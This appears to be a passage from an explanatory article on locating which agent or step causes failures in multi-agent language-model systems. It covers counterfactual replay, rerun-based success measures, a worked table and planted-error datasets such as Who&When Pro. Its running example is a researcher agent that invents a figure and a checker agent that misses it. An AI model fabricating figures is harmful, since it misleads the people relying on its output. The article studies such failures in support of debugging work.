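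A team of two agents, one planning and the other writing the solution, was trained on mathematics problems and then solved 82.8% of the problems in a standard test. A team trained with the same number of runs, but with one score shared by every message in a run, solved 74.5%.

It is unclear whether this would work for larger teams. The researchers also tested longer chains of agents, which they did not train, and scored alternative first messages twice, using separate sets of continuations. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first message made little difference to the result, so the scores gave little basis for a ranking.

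*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a simpler approach: deleting an agent's message and checking how the result changes. In the museum example, the task would still fail without the researcher's message because the writer would have no figure, so the invented figure would seem to have done no harm. Replacing the message with a different one would give a more useful comparison.

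### Replaying a run with one step changed

The most direct way to test whether a step caused a failure is to restore the run to the moment before that step, change the step and let the agents continue. But language models' output is partly random, so a rerun that succeeds after the change might also have succeeded without it. Developers need to compare many reruns with the change to many without it.

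In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied single agents that fix software, not teams. They took failed runs, restarted the agent from various steps without changing anything, and counted how often it then succeeded. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time when restarted before a step and 20% when restarted after it, that step cut its chance of success by two thirds.

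Analysing 47 failures of the main agent took 15,576 reruns, or about 331 per failure. Even with 32 reruns from a step, the estimated success rate from that step is typically off by about 8 percentage points. In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for half of the loss. Repeating the whole procedure would identify the same worst step only an estimated 28% of the time.

They also asked four AI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run. They tested 95 of the marked steps, and the success rate didn't fall at 64 of them. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. At that step, the agent was usually still reading files and hadn't yet changed any code. The two newest models also marked mistakes in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. A human annotator was more careful about successful runs, but the success rate still didn't fall at five of the ten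 steps tested.

Measuring success rates avoids having to choose between the two rules, because it can divide responsibility for a failure among several agents. The next table applies Shen's measure to the museum example, assuming that the task fails only if the researcher invents a figure and the checker misses it.

| How often the researcher invents a figure | How often the checker catches it | Chance of success before step 1 | After step 1 | After step 2 | Lost by researcher | Lost by checker |
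|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0% | 40 points | 50 points |
| 20% | 90% | 98% | 90% | 0% | 8 points | 90 points |
| 20% | 10% | 82% | 10% | 0% | 72 points | 10 points |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 points | 50 points |

Most of the loss comes from the checker's rare lapse if the checker is reliable, and from the researcher if the checker is poor, because a poor checker is unlikely to save the task anyway.

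The last row shows a weakness in the measure. A researcher agent that *always* invents a figure shows no drop at step 1, because the measure compares each action with what the agent usually does. But a correct figure there would have made the task succeed, so the invention is still a decisive error under the 2025 definition. Some of the steps where Shen and colleagues found no drop could be such habitual mistakes. The training method of Chen, Sun and colleagues has the same weakness. If every alternative message contains an invented figure, the researcher can't learn from comparing them to stop inventing figures.

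Replay also requires restoring everything that affected the original run. Chen, Sun and colleagues can do this exactly, because their agents read only text that the log contains. If a team of agents searches the web, a page may have changed since the first run, and restoring the log won't bring back the earlier version. Shen and colleagues ran their agents without a network connection and compared every replayed step with the original, but they could still reconstruct only 74% of the runs.

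Chen, Wang and colleagues reduced the amount of rerunning by changing up to three suspected steps in each failed run and watching only the next three steps. They found that many tasks would fail even after a correction because the system had other faults, and that longer reruns added more random variation. Their method raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%. But it only tests whether the agents' behaviour improves for a few steps, which is weaker evidence than a completed task.

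Researchers can also create failures with a known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), a dataset called Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by planting one error in a successful run. Researchers kept a run only if the planted error made it fail, and they labelled the step where they had planted it. These labels are much stronger evidence of cause than an expert's opinion, although planted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own.

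The labels still follow the first of the two rules. If the dataset builders plant an invented figure in the researcher agent's step and the checker catches it, the task succeeds and they discard the run. If the checker misses it, they keep the run and label the researcher's step as the cause. A model trained on these runs would get many examples of the checker failing, but would never learn to name the checker as the cause.
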